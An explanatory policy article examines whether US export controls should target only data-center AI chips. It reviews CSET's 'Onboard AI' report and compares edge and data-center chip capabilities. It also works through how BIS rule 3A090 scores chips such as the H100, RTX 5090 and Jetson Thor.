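# Export controls on data-center chips and edge AI chips: what CSET's "Onboard AI" report shows

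## What does the CSET report say, and does it call for export controls?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government license before sending an item to certain countries or users. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The rules mainly cover data-center chips, also called accelerators, which are high-power processors that work in large linked groups. Most chips are used outside data centers. Phones, cars, drones and robots carry edge chips, which are small, low-power processors that run AI on the device itself. Consumer GPUs, the graphics processors made for personal computers, use more power than edge chips but less than data-center chips, and they often run AI well.

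One argument for limiting export controls to data-center chips is that edge chips cannot run the strongest models and are too widespread to control. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023) provides evidence on whether edge chips can run those models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the report in August 2023. Kyle Miller is an analyst at CSET. Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow there and has a doctorate in electrical engineering. He has also served on the staff of the US National Security Council, according to his CSET staff biography, *Andrew Lohn*.

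Miller and Lohn studied onboard AI, or edge AI, which runs on a device with no help from a remote computer. They looked only at inference, which means running a finished model on new inputs, for instance to pick out a truck in a video frame. They left out training, the stage that makes a model from data, since hardly anyone would try to train a large model on a drone.

Devices with weak chips often can't rely on a data center to run their AI instead. A self-driving car has to respond to sudden changes on the road, and sending data to a distant server and back takes too long. A surgical robot can malfunction when its network connection drops. In war, an enemy can jam the connection, intercept it or use it to locate the soldier carrying the device. The US Army has a program to put small data centers on ground vehicles, which would run AI for many nearby devices, but Miller and Lohn point out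 that every device relying on such a hub loses its AI if the hub fails. Privacy is another obstacle. Apple encrypts the user data sent to its cloud, so its engineers had to make face recognition run on the iPhone itself.

### How Miller and Lohn worked

Miller and Lohn relied mostly on desk research. They chose devices that operate in the air, in space and on land, and collected public specifications for the chips inside them. They then looked up the best models on standard benchmarks, using the website Papers With Code and then the original papers, because the site had gaps and some errors. The model data run to December 2022. Finally, they compared each model's requirements with each chip's capabilities and, where the best model would not fit, estimated how well a model that did fit would perform.

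"Onboard AI" mainly compares models and chips by number of calculations. FLOPs count the calculations a task needs, while FLOPS measure how many a chip does per second. A chip also needs enough working memory to hold the model and enough memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from that memory per second. The report found very little data on most models' memory requirements, and makers of chips and models often used units that do not match. Its judgments about which model fits which device are therefore fairly rough estimates from specifications.

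"Onboard AI" also excludes cases where a device uses computing power from a nearby server or other devices. This keeps the question simple, but it means the study doesn't cover a drone that sends its video to a computer in a truck.

### The drone test

The most concrete comparison concerns object detectors, models that draw a labeled box around each thing they recognize in an image. Miller and Lohn used two models from the YOLOv7 family, released in 2022. YOLOv7's specifications were open and its code was easy to get, though the best detector of the time scored higher, at about 65% on the same benchmark.

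| | YOLOv7-E6E (large) | YOLOv7-tiny (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the numbers that make up the model) | 151.7 million | 6.2 million |
| Calculations per image | 843.2 billion | 13.8 billion |
| Mean average precision | 56.8% | 38.7% |

Mean average precision combines two measures of a detector's performance, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box that a human drew. If the operator sets the detector to include less certain finds, recall goes up and precision usually goes down. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for one kind of object, and mean average precision is the average of those areas across all the kinds in the benchmark. A score of 56.8% is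 therefore not the share of objects that the model finds.

The small model has about 25 times fewer parameters and does about 60 times fewer calculations. It could run on a low-power chip that a small drone can carry. The large model runs on GPU boards that are too big for such a drone and would drain its battery. Miller and Lohn put the loss at "about 35%", but their figures give 18.1 points, or about 32%.

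Those scores come from the YOLOv7 developers' paper. Miller and Lohn themselves ran both models on one photograph of people and trucks from an article about the war in Ukraine. They set both models to show only detections with a confidence above 25% and did no fine-tuning (extra training for the task). The large model drew more accurate boxes and got more labels right, often with higher confidence. They offer the picture as an illustration, and one photograph can't be much more than that. They don't report testing either model in flight or on a drone's own processor.

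The small model scores 18 points lower, but it achieves about two thirds of the large model's score with a sixtieth of the calculations, which is a good trade for many jobs. Training for a narrow job can also change the score a great deal. In their notes, Miller and Lohn cite researchers who adapted YOLO models to spot small drones and reached nearly 96%, though they expect smaller versions, on real moving drones, to do worse. Another team tested object-recognition models on more realistic images and saw performance fall by 40 to 45%. Either effect is about as large as the gap between the two models. The test is therefore good evidence that a small model does worse than a larger version on the same benchmark, but much weaker evidence of how well a particular drone will do a particular job.

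Miller and Lohn reach broadly the same conclusion for satellites, where radiation adds to the difficulty, and for cars, where safety rules do. Phone translation was an exception. They translated several pages of French from European Parliament proceedings and the newspaper *Le Monde* with Google's online translator, which runs in data centers, and with the offline version, which runs on a phone. They scored the English with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The online version averaged 0.35 and the offline one 0.29.

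That is a drop of about 17%, which Miller and Lohn consider small for practical purposes. BLEU is a crude measure because it counts a good synonym as an error. They did find one mistake that could matter. In a news story about an air raid siren in Kyiv, a reader of the offline version could think that three leaders had gone to a shelter, when only Ursula von der Leyen had. They attribute the narrow gap to a shortage of good bilingual text, which limits translation before computing power does, so a bigger model gains little. However, they found too little data on the size and computing needs of translation models to apply their full method, and they present the case in an appendix as a good example of a consumer use in which onboard AI works well.

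### The recommendations, and what is missing from them

Miller and Lohn end with three recommendations. Officials and developers should accept that AI will often perform worse in the field than in the laboratory, and test it accordingly. They should remember that hardware limits also constrain adversaries. And they should support research that narrows the gap by improving onboard chips and making models smaller and faster. Developers can shrink a model through pruning, which removes parameters, or quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, so that it needs less memory and computing.

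In "Onboard AI," Miller and Lohn do not discuss trade or mention export controls anywhere in the main text, the four appendices or the 165 endnotes. They also do not discuss whether a government could control edge chips.

*Onboard AI* comes closest to giving advice on export controls in a remark under its second recommendation. The remark concerns an adversary that can neither make nor acquire the most powerful data-center hardware, which is roughly the position that US controls try to create. That lack "may not limit their ability to compete on the battlefield" or in other uses at the edge, and some adversaries may also put up with worse performance. If this is advice on export controls at all, it is a warning that controls on data-center chips might have little effect on weapons. CSET's one-page *Summary of 'Onboard AI'* differs slightly, saying that an adversary's devices may be "constrained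 by indigenous technology production". That wording suggests that a country that has to rely on its own chip industry could end up with worse onboard AI, but it leaves open which chips a government should restrict.

### Where the argument for data-center controls comes from

Set out in full, the policy argument runs:

1. Edge chips cannot run the most capable AI models.
2. Edge chips are too dispersed for anyone to control.
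3. Therefore export controls should target data-center chips.

Miller and Lohn supply evidence for the first premise, mostly from 2022 vision models, but none for the second. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the most capable models are the ones worth keeping from an adversary. If the danger is a small detector on a cheap drone, the conclusion can be wrong even if both premises are true.

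The two premises do appear together in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and AI policy institutes. They argue that computing power is the part of AI that governments can most easily control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. The researchers grant that nobody could regulate every use of every model, but they argue that regulation is feasible in the fairly small number of data centers that do much of the computing behind the leading models.

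In a footnote to that passage, Sastry and colleagues say they expect edge devices such as smartphones to do a lot of inference, but they do not expect those chips "to be suited for training or executing the most powerful AI models". Because this hardware is so decentralized, they also do not expect "a single actor" to control most of it.

The footnote supports both premises less well than it appears to. The footnote's reason for the first premise is that the most powerful models need many chips with fast links between them, and good network connections "to serve users". But an army or a criminal group that wants one working copy does not need to serve millions of users, and Sastry and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a single copy can run on a relatively small amount of computing power, which makes it very hard to detect. In the second premise, it is not obvious who the "single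 actor" is. One company or government may never run most of the world's phones, but a regulator can require a license for the chips that go into them without running the phones, so the claim that nobody can control most edge computing does not show that export rules cannot cover edge chips.

Sastry and colleagues don't turn the two premises into a proposal about exports either. They describe the US chip rules, which already focus on data-center chips, as one example of what governments do, and say explicitly that they are not judging whether that policy is wise. They do recommend that governments leave consumer-scale computing alone, but their reasons are that rules reaching into everyone's devices would threaten privacy and concentrate power. Rules on data-center AI chips would affect almost no one directly, since by their estimate such chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced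 in 2022 and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. This is arguably a better reason for the conclusion than the second premise, because it holds even if edge chips turn out to be controllable.

They also acknowledge that such measures cannot reliably reach the hardware that runs small specialized models, and they name specialized military AI as a case that probably needs another approach. They agree with Miller and Lohn on that point, but they cite the CSET report only for ways to make inference cheaper, such as distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another.

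US lawmakers have also distinguished between data-center and edge chips. Their draft Chip Security Act covers data-center GPUs but not consumer hardware or edge devices, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

### CSET's comment to BIS, and later work

CSET did advise BIS on its chip controls, five months after *Onboard AI* came out. BIS had revised the rules in October 2023 and asked for public comments, and CSET (2024) replied on January 17, 2024. The reply lists two other CSET analysts, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, as contacts. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip might rent time on one in another country, and the reply discusses whether BIS should stop American cloud companies from selling that service.

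CSET advised against banning Chinese developers from renting chips through American cloud companies. The October 2023 rules had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies that buy restricted chips for their data centers abroad. Few Chinese developers seemed to be renting from American firms, though the number could grow if the best chips available inside China fell further behind. A ban would send those customers to cloud companies in other countries or to Chinese chipmakers, and the US government would lose useful information about what they were building. A ban would also be legally difficult because BIS treats cloud access as a service, and most of its powers apply to goods, software and technology. It would have to rely on its narrower power over what American citizens and companies may support.

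The second half of the comment is about how BIS could monitor the training of very large models. CSET thought a threshold based on the amount of computing was imperfect but probably the best tool available. It also warned that developers have strong reasons to reduce the computing they need for both training and inference. That warning is relevant to the first premise, since a model that needs less computing is easier to fit on a small chip. CSET does not discuss edge chips in the comment. It takes controls on data-center chips as given and considers how far they should extend into the cloud.

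A search of the authors' other work found related subjects but not the two-premise argument. Lohn testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on April 30, 2026, about China's acquisition of data, including by hacking, according to CSET's summary (2026). Miller spoke to WIRED in November 2025 for a story about the US military's interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline; CSET noted the story in *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). Miller's staff page, CSET's *Kyle Miller*, also lists *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report on enforcement, particularly on how to check where a chip has ended up by timing signals sent to it or sending an inspector.

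## Why do chips on drones, satellites and cars run weaker models, and is that still so?

Four things limit the AI a device can run: how many calculations its chip does per second, how much memory the chip has, how fast it can read that memory, and how much power and weight the device can spare. Miller and Lohn collected such figures for about thirty chips. Two of these, both released by NVIDIA in 2022, show the size of the gap between data-center and edge hardware: the H100 PCIe, a data-center chip, and the Jetson AGX Orin 32GB, an edge module for robots and similar machines.

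| | H100 PCIe | Jetson AGX Orin 32GB | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (16-bit) | 204.9 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 31 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,039 GB/s | 204.8 GB/s | 10 |
| Power | 350 W | 40 W | 9 |

The number of calculations a chip can do per second sets a minimum time for a job, so a task of 10 trillion calculations takes the Orin at least 1.5 seconds. Memory usually determines whether a model can run at all, because a chip that can't hold the whole model has to keep fetching parts of it from storage, which is very slow. Bandwidth matters most for language models, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for every piece of text it produces. All these limits stem from limits on power and weight. The H100 draws nearly six times the 60 watts that the solar arrays on a briefcase-sized satellite can generate, and Miller and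 Lohn note that packaging can make a chip ten times heavier.

Too little memory can stop a model from running, while too few calculations per second only slow it down. Miller and Lohn sometimes treat a slow model as one that cannot run, and a rough estimate of the running times changes both their satellite and car cases.

### The satellite

In 2020 the European Space Agency flew a small AI model on a briefcase-sized satellite. The model discarded images that were more than 70% cloud, which saved memory and radio bandwidth. It ran on the Myriad 2, a low-power vision chip from Intel, and reached 96% accuracy.

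Miller and Lohn asked whether the same chip could run the best image classifiers, which sort photographs into hundreds of categories. Their example, CoAtNet-7, scores 90.88% on the ImageNet benchmark and needs 2,586 billion calculations per image. Intel rates the chip at 1,000 billion calculations per second, which Miller and Lohn suspect is too high. They conclude that the model uses more than twice the satellite's computing power, but this compares a total (calculations per image) with a rate (calculations per second). At the rated speed, the chip would take 2.6 seconds per image, and probably longer in practice. That is too slow for tracking a moving object, but a satellite choosing which pictures to send to the ground can often wait a few seconds.

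Memory is a harder limit. CoAtNet-7's 2.44 billion parameters take up 4.9 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, but the chip has 4 GB of memory. They would fit at 8 bits each, but the model might not stay accurate enough.

A smaller model avoids the problem. DaViT-B needs 46.4 billion calculations per image, which take about 0.05 seconds, and scores 86.9%, a loss of 4 points. Miller and Lohn write that it has six times fewer parameters than CoAtNet-7 and needs seven times fewer calculations, but their own table shows 28 times fewer parameters and 56 times fewer calculations. The ratios in their text roughly fit DaViT-H, another model in the table, which scores 90.2% and would take a third of a second per image. They expected DaViT-H to run into memory limits, but its parameters take up only 0.7 GB at 16 bits. If it does fit, the satellite loses less than one point of accuracy.

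The case is much stronger for satellites that have to last for years. The Myriad 2 had no protection against radiation, which was acceptable for a short experiment. The fastest radiation-hardened chip in Miller and Lohn's table does 3.7 billion calculations per second. On that chip, DaViT-B would need at least 12 seconds per image, and CoAtNet-7 would need almost 12 minutes even if it fit in memory. Operators also can't replace the chip once the satellite is in orbit.

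### The car

A car has a large battery, but safety rules and industry standards require its computers to run on a separate power supply. Tesla therefore designed its self-driving chip for a 100-watt power budget, and Miller and Lohn list the chip itself at 36 watts. The chip has to process images from several cameras in real time, which they put at about 30 images per second.

"Onboard AI" puts the chip's speed at 600 billion calculations per second. The best real-time detector in its data, YOLOv7-E6E (the large model from the drone test), needs 843 billion per image, so the report treats it as too big. According to the report, the chip probably has enough computing power for the third-best detector, YOLOv7-E6, which needs 515 billion per image. At that speed, though, the chip would process about 0.7 images per second with the best detector and 1.2 with the third-best, both too slow for driving.

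However, their table also lists the chip at 73.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate it could in theory process 87 images per second with the best detector and 143 with the third-best. The higher rating is more than 100 times the lower one, probably because it covers the circuits built for AI, while the lower one covers only the chip's general graphics circuits. Miller and Lohn say in an appendix that they "cannot reliably compare" many models and processors because of such mismatched units.

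Their detector data give another reason to distrust the lower ratings. They list NVIDIA's V100, an older data-center chip, at 28.3 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, but also record it running a detector, YOLOv7-D6, at 44 images per second, which takes 35.5 trillion calculations per second. The listed figure must therefore be too low, most likely because it omits the V100's dedicated AI circuits.

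The figure of 87 images per second is also a maximum. The cameras have to share it, real software runs slower, and the detector has to stay accurate at 8 bits. Tesla's former head of AI said in 2018 that computing limits kept the company from deploying larger, more accurate networks, but this chip came out in 2019. It is unclear whether the newer chip forced Tesla to use a weaker detector.

A smaller detector can also score only modestly lower. In the same table, RTMDet-x scores 52.8% using a sixth of the calculations that YOLOv7-E6E needs to score 56.8%.

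### Why language models depend on bandwidth

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the chip normally has to read every parameter of the model from memory. This gives a simple limit for a single user:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory**

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each token. The Orin reads 204.8 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 51 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The H100's limit is about 510. The Orin's calculating speed matters less here, because each token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 16 billion, and the Orin could do that more than 400 times a second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB at 4 bits and does not fit in the Orin's 32 GB.

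These examples rely on quantization, which rounds each parameter so that it fits in fewer bits. The rounding to 4 bits is coarse, because a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. But a 4-bit model needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and the chip can read it four times as fast. Some chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. How much accuracy is lost depends on the model and the task. For the satellite's cloud detector, going from 32 bits to 16 made almost no difference to accuracy.

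Quantization has made one of Miller and Lohn's examples out of date. They wrote that even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models used up the capacity of many data-center GPUs, and they had to shorten its input to run it on a V100 with 16 GB of memory. The model's 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, but only 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an entry-level edge module.

A mixture-of-experts model also reduces how much data the chip reads, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model from 2025, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The whole model still has to fit in memory, where it takes up roughly 15 GB at 4 bits. But the chip reads only about 1.5 GB per token, which raises the Orin's limit to around 135 tokens per second.

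### How much edge chips have improved

In 2025 NVIDIA released the Jetson Thor, which improved on the AGX Orin much more in computing speed and memory size than in memory bandwidth. The last column below shows the formula's result for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

| Module | Release | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 2022 | 8 GB | 68 GB/s | 15 W | 17 |
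| Jetson AGX Orin 32GB | 2022 | 32 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 40 W | 51 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2025 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 130 W | 68 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 2027 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 40 W | 30 |

NVIDIA's *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025), the source of the Thor figures, puts Thor's AI computing power at up to 7.5 times that of the AGX Orin. That ratio seems to overstate Thor's advantage, because NVIDIA's comparison of its developer kits rates Thor in 4-bit operations and the Orin in a unit that normally means 8-bit operations. At 8 bits, the ratio is closer to four. Thor's memory bandwidth is only a third higher than the Orin's.

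In Maheshwari's benchmarks, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B produced 112 tokens per second on the AGX Orin and 151 on Thor. Thor was 1.34 times as fast, which almost exactly matches the ratio of the two bandwidths. (Both speeds exceed the limits in the table because the modules served up to eight requests at once, and several requests can share one reading of the parameters.) Some models gained far more than bandwidth alone can explain. Qwen3-32B, for example, ran 4.7 times as fast on Thor. Thor also ran a 70-billion-parameter model, which would not fit on the 32 GB Orin, at 12.6 tokens per second.

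But Thor draws too much power for many devices. Even at its lowest setting, 40 watts, it would use two thirds of the small satellite's peak power. NVIDIA has announced a smaller version, the T3000, with 32 GB of memory and the same 273 GB/s of bandwidth, according to the trade site Verdict. *엔비디아, 차세대 로봇용 AI 컴퓨터 공개…휴머노이드 시장 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the T3000 needs about half the T5000's power and space and will go on sale in the first quarter of 2027.

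For small drones, the Orin Nano line is more relevant. NVIDIA (2026) says the Orin Nano 2, which it markets for uses including delivery and inspection drones, doubles its predecessor's performance at running models. The specifications in Hardware Compass' *Bemutatkozott az NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 modul* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware site, suggest a more modest change. The module is rated at 78 trillion operations per second, against 67 trillion for the current Orin Nano kit. Memory stays at 8 GB, and the module can draw up to 40 watts.

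### Training frontier models, running them, and matching last year's

The claim that edge chips "cannot run the strongest models" is easy to confuse with two others: that they cannot train such models, and that they cannot run anything as good as the best models of a year ago. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Edge chips cannot train frontier models, and nothing suggests this will change soon. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Thor does at most 517 trillion 8-bit calculations per second without shortcuts, so a single module would need about 30,000 years. A thousand modules would need about 30 years if they worked together perfectly, and would take longer in practice because training also requires fast links between chips.

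Edge chips also cannot run today's best models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, the leading model when *Onboard AI* came out, at 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, those would take up 900 GB, seven times Thor's memory. The companies behind the best models also mostly don't release the parameters, so outsiders can't load them onto any device. Epoch AI found in May that the best models anyone can download trailed the closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Both figures include open models far too large for an edge chip.

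The claim about last year's models is much weaker. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with open models small enough for one high-end gaming GPU, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models did as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on it. An 8-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 61%, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024.

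Miller and Lohn asked whether the demands of AI models would grow faster than edge hardware improved. The largest models kept growing, but the model size needed to reach a given score fell sharply, which has helped edge devices more than the new chips have. The AGX Orin from 2022 can run the DeepSeek model and can hold the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 71%.

These scores may overstate how useful small models are on a device. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Its table includes a likely example, Tencent's tiny Hunyuan-4B, which scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%. Many of the best small models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 51 tokens per second, 10,000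 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes, which is too slow for avoiding obstacles, though acceptable for planning a route.

A gaming GPU is not an edge chip. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, the same as the AGX Orin, so roughly the same models fit on both, but the Orin runs them much more slowly. Even the previous generation's RTX 4090 has about five times the Orin's memory bandwidth, and it uses 450 watts. Devices with less memory run models that are further behind the best ones. The investor Tunguz claims that Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, caught up with GPT-4o after 23 months, though the comparison seems to rest mainly on a test of short programming problems.

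The lag may also be growing for the largest open models. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a leading open model, in roughly 18 months. That is one practitioner's guess, but the wait is longer than the lag Epoch AI measured in 2025. All of these comparisons concern language models. A drone that has to pick out a truck in a video frame needs a good detector, and language models' better scores on science questions do not show that the drone's detector has improved.

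## How do US rules single out data-center chips, and could edge chips be controlled?

BIS has the legal power to restrict edge chips, but US rules leave most of them alone because BIS wrote an exemption for chips that are not meant for data centers. The exemption stops at a fixed level of performance, and the newest edge chips are getting close to it.

The rules center on entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the list of goods that may need an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the entry. The first version was based on a chip's calculating speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Chip designers soon got around it by disabling some of a chip's links or cores and selling the weaker version in China. CSET lists NVIDIA's A800 and H800 among these weaker chips.

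A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with a test based on two numbers and how a chip is marketed.

### The two numbers and the marketing test

The first number is total processing performance:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers**

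A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

Many chips can also skip multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Makers tend to advertise the resulting speed, which is often double, but the rule counts only the speed without sparsity.

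The second number is performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, BIS was trying to stop buyers from getting around a limit on single chips by linking many smaller ones. A chip that scores 1,600 on 270 square millimeters of silicon is far below the main limit, but three of them match a chip that scores 4,800.

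The thresholds below come from 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the thresholds on either of that tier's two lines.

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | any |
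| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A note to the entry exempts any chip that both is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and scores below 4,800. BIS said in 2023 that it added the note so that the wider thresholds would not catch more and more ordinary chips as those chips improved.

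The exemption does not cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, whatever they are for. The seller of a gaming card this powerful can still use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a sale to China, the seller notifies BIS in advance, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. The exception does not cover military users or uses.

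### How four chips score

NVIDIA publishes the speeds of its chips with sparsity, so each has to be halved first.

| Chip | Advertised operations per second | Without sparsity | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe (data center) | 3,026 trillion | 1,513 trillion | 8 | 12,104 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (consumer) | 3,352 trillion | 1,676 trillion | 4 | 6,704 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 (edge) | 2,070 trillion | 1,035 trillion | 4 | 4,140 |
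| Jetson AGX Orin 32GB (edge) | 200 trillion | 100 trillion | 8 | 800 |

Miller and Lohn give a lower speed for the H100, which probably leaves out the chip's AI circuits. At that speed, the H100 would score only about 3,300, below the main limit, even though it is the best-known target of the controls.

The rules have never covered only data-center chips. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, is 40% over the ceiling. NVIDIA had the same problem with the previous generation, and CSET's list of cut-down chips includes that generation's RTX 4090D, also a gaming card.

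Thor reaches 86% of the performance ceiling, so a successor only 16% faster would need a license or an exception for China, even if NVIDIA sold it solely for robots. Thor also stays outside the controls only as long as NVIDIA doesn't market it for data centers. If NVIDIA did, the chip would need a silicon area of more than 2,587 square millimeters to escape both tiers, about three times what standard chipmaking machines can print in one piece.

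The chips in small drones score far below the thresholds in 3A090. The AGX Orin scores half the lowest threshold. The Orin Nano 2 would score at most 624 if its rated 78 trillion operations are on 8-bit numbers. Neither chip would come under 3A090 even if BIS removed the exemption.

### How firm is the line?

BIS was unsure how to define a data-center chip. In the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to "more specifically define" chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and how to limit the rule to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems.

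In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (interim final rule), published in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald called the problem of telling data-center chips from consumer chips "to some extent intractable". The table shows the difficulty. A gaming card and a data-center chip do the same kind of arithmetic, and labeling a card for gaming does not stop anyone from putting it in a server.

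Fist and Grunewald's more important point is that some of the AI uses BIS worries about require far fewer chips than others. BIS's stated concerns include autonomous weapons, target recognition and surveillance as well as very large general-purpose models. When they wrote, training a leading general-purpose model took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while a leading model for a narrow job, such as classifying images or steering a robot, took tens to hundreds. They estimated that by 2025 smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips a year into China if enforcement did not change, which would be plenty for the narrow models. Developers could also train such models fairly cheaply on gaming GPUs that needed no license.

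The controls therefore work best against projects that need a large number of chips in one place, and training a target-recognition model for a drone does not require this.

CSET's 2024 analysis found that the rules may also cover some CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. BIS probably did not mean to control them, since it left them off the list of chip types in 3A090. But designers have been adding circuits for matrix arithmetic, the main computation in AI models, and those circuits raise the CPUs' scores. Out of more than 900 AI chip products, CSET identified four CPUs that might need a full license for export to China: Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy. Another 13, all Intel Xeon server processors, appeared to qualify for the notification route.

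The Xeons are better examples of ordinary processors than Tesla's D1, because companies buy them to run all sorts of software, while Tesla built the D1 to train AI. The Xeons' scores are also uncertain, because CPU makers rarely publish operations per second and BIS had not said whether to use a processor's normal clock speed or its faster "boost" speed.

One alternative would depend less on labels. In 2023, BIS asked for ideas on chips that physically cannot join a large cluster. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly within their group but could not send or receive more than 1 GB per second outside it. Such a limit would target large-scale training much more directly than a test based on how chips are marketed. It would not restrict inference on a single device, which needs no link to other chips.

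### What changed in 2026

The most visible change loosened the controls. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling NVIDIA's H200 to China. The bureau had previously presumed it would deny license applications for these sales. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 GB per second to and from memory. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the ceiling for gaming cards.

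The conditions require the exporter to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments to China will not exceed 50% of that product's shipments to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that even sales within the 50% cap would dramatically improve China's capabilities.

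In July, more Chinese buyers had US licenses for Nvidia's H200, but deliveries were negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China's government was part of the reason, letting the first chips in under its own import licenses, granted case by case, as James (2026) reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET analysts behind the 2024 comment to BIS, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

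On November 17 NVIDIA announced that it had stopped the shipments. It had sold $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It left Chinese data-center revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The January rule still allows license applications, but NVIDIA is not using it.

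That same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on renting chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a license to send controlled chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds a license requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

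"Large amounts" means a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 990 H100 PCIe chips would reach that score. About 2,900 Thor modules would too, but they would not count because the new requirement applies only to chips that 3A090 and its related entries already cover.

The draft Chip Security Act in Congress also leaves out edge devices. It is meant to help officials find out where exported chips end up.

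### Could BIS control edge chips?

BIS already controls edge chips in some cases. A separate entry, 3A991.p, covers a much wider range of weaker chips, explicitly including CPUs, for anti-terrorism reasons. It restricts sales to far fewer countries than 3A090 does, but BIS would not have to create a new legal category to control edge chips.

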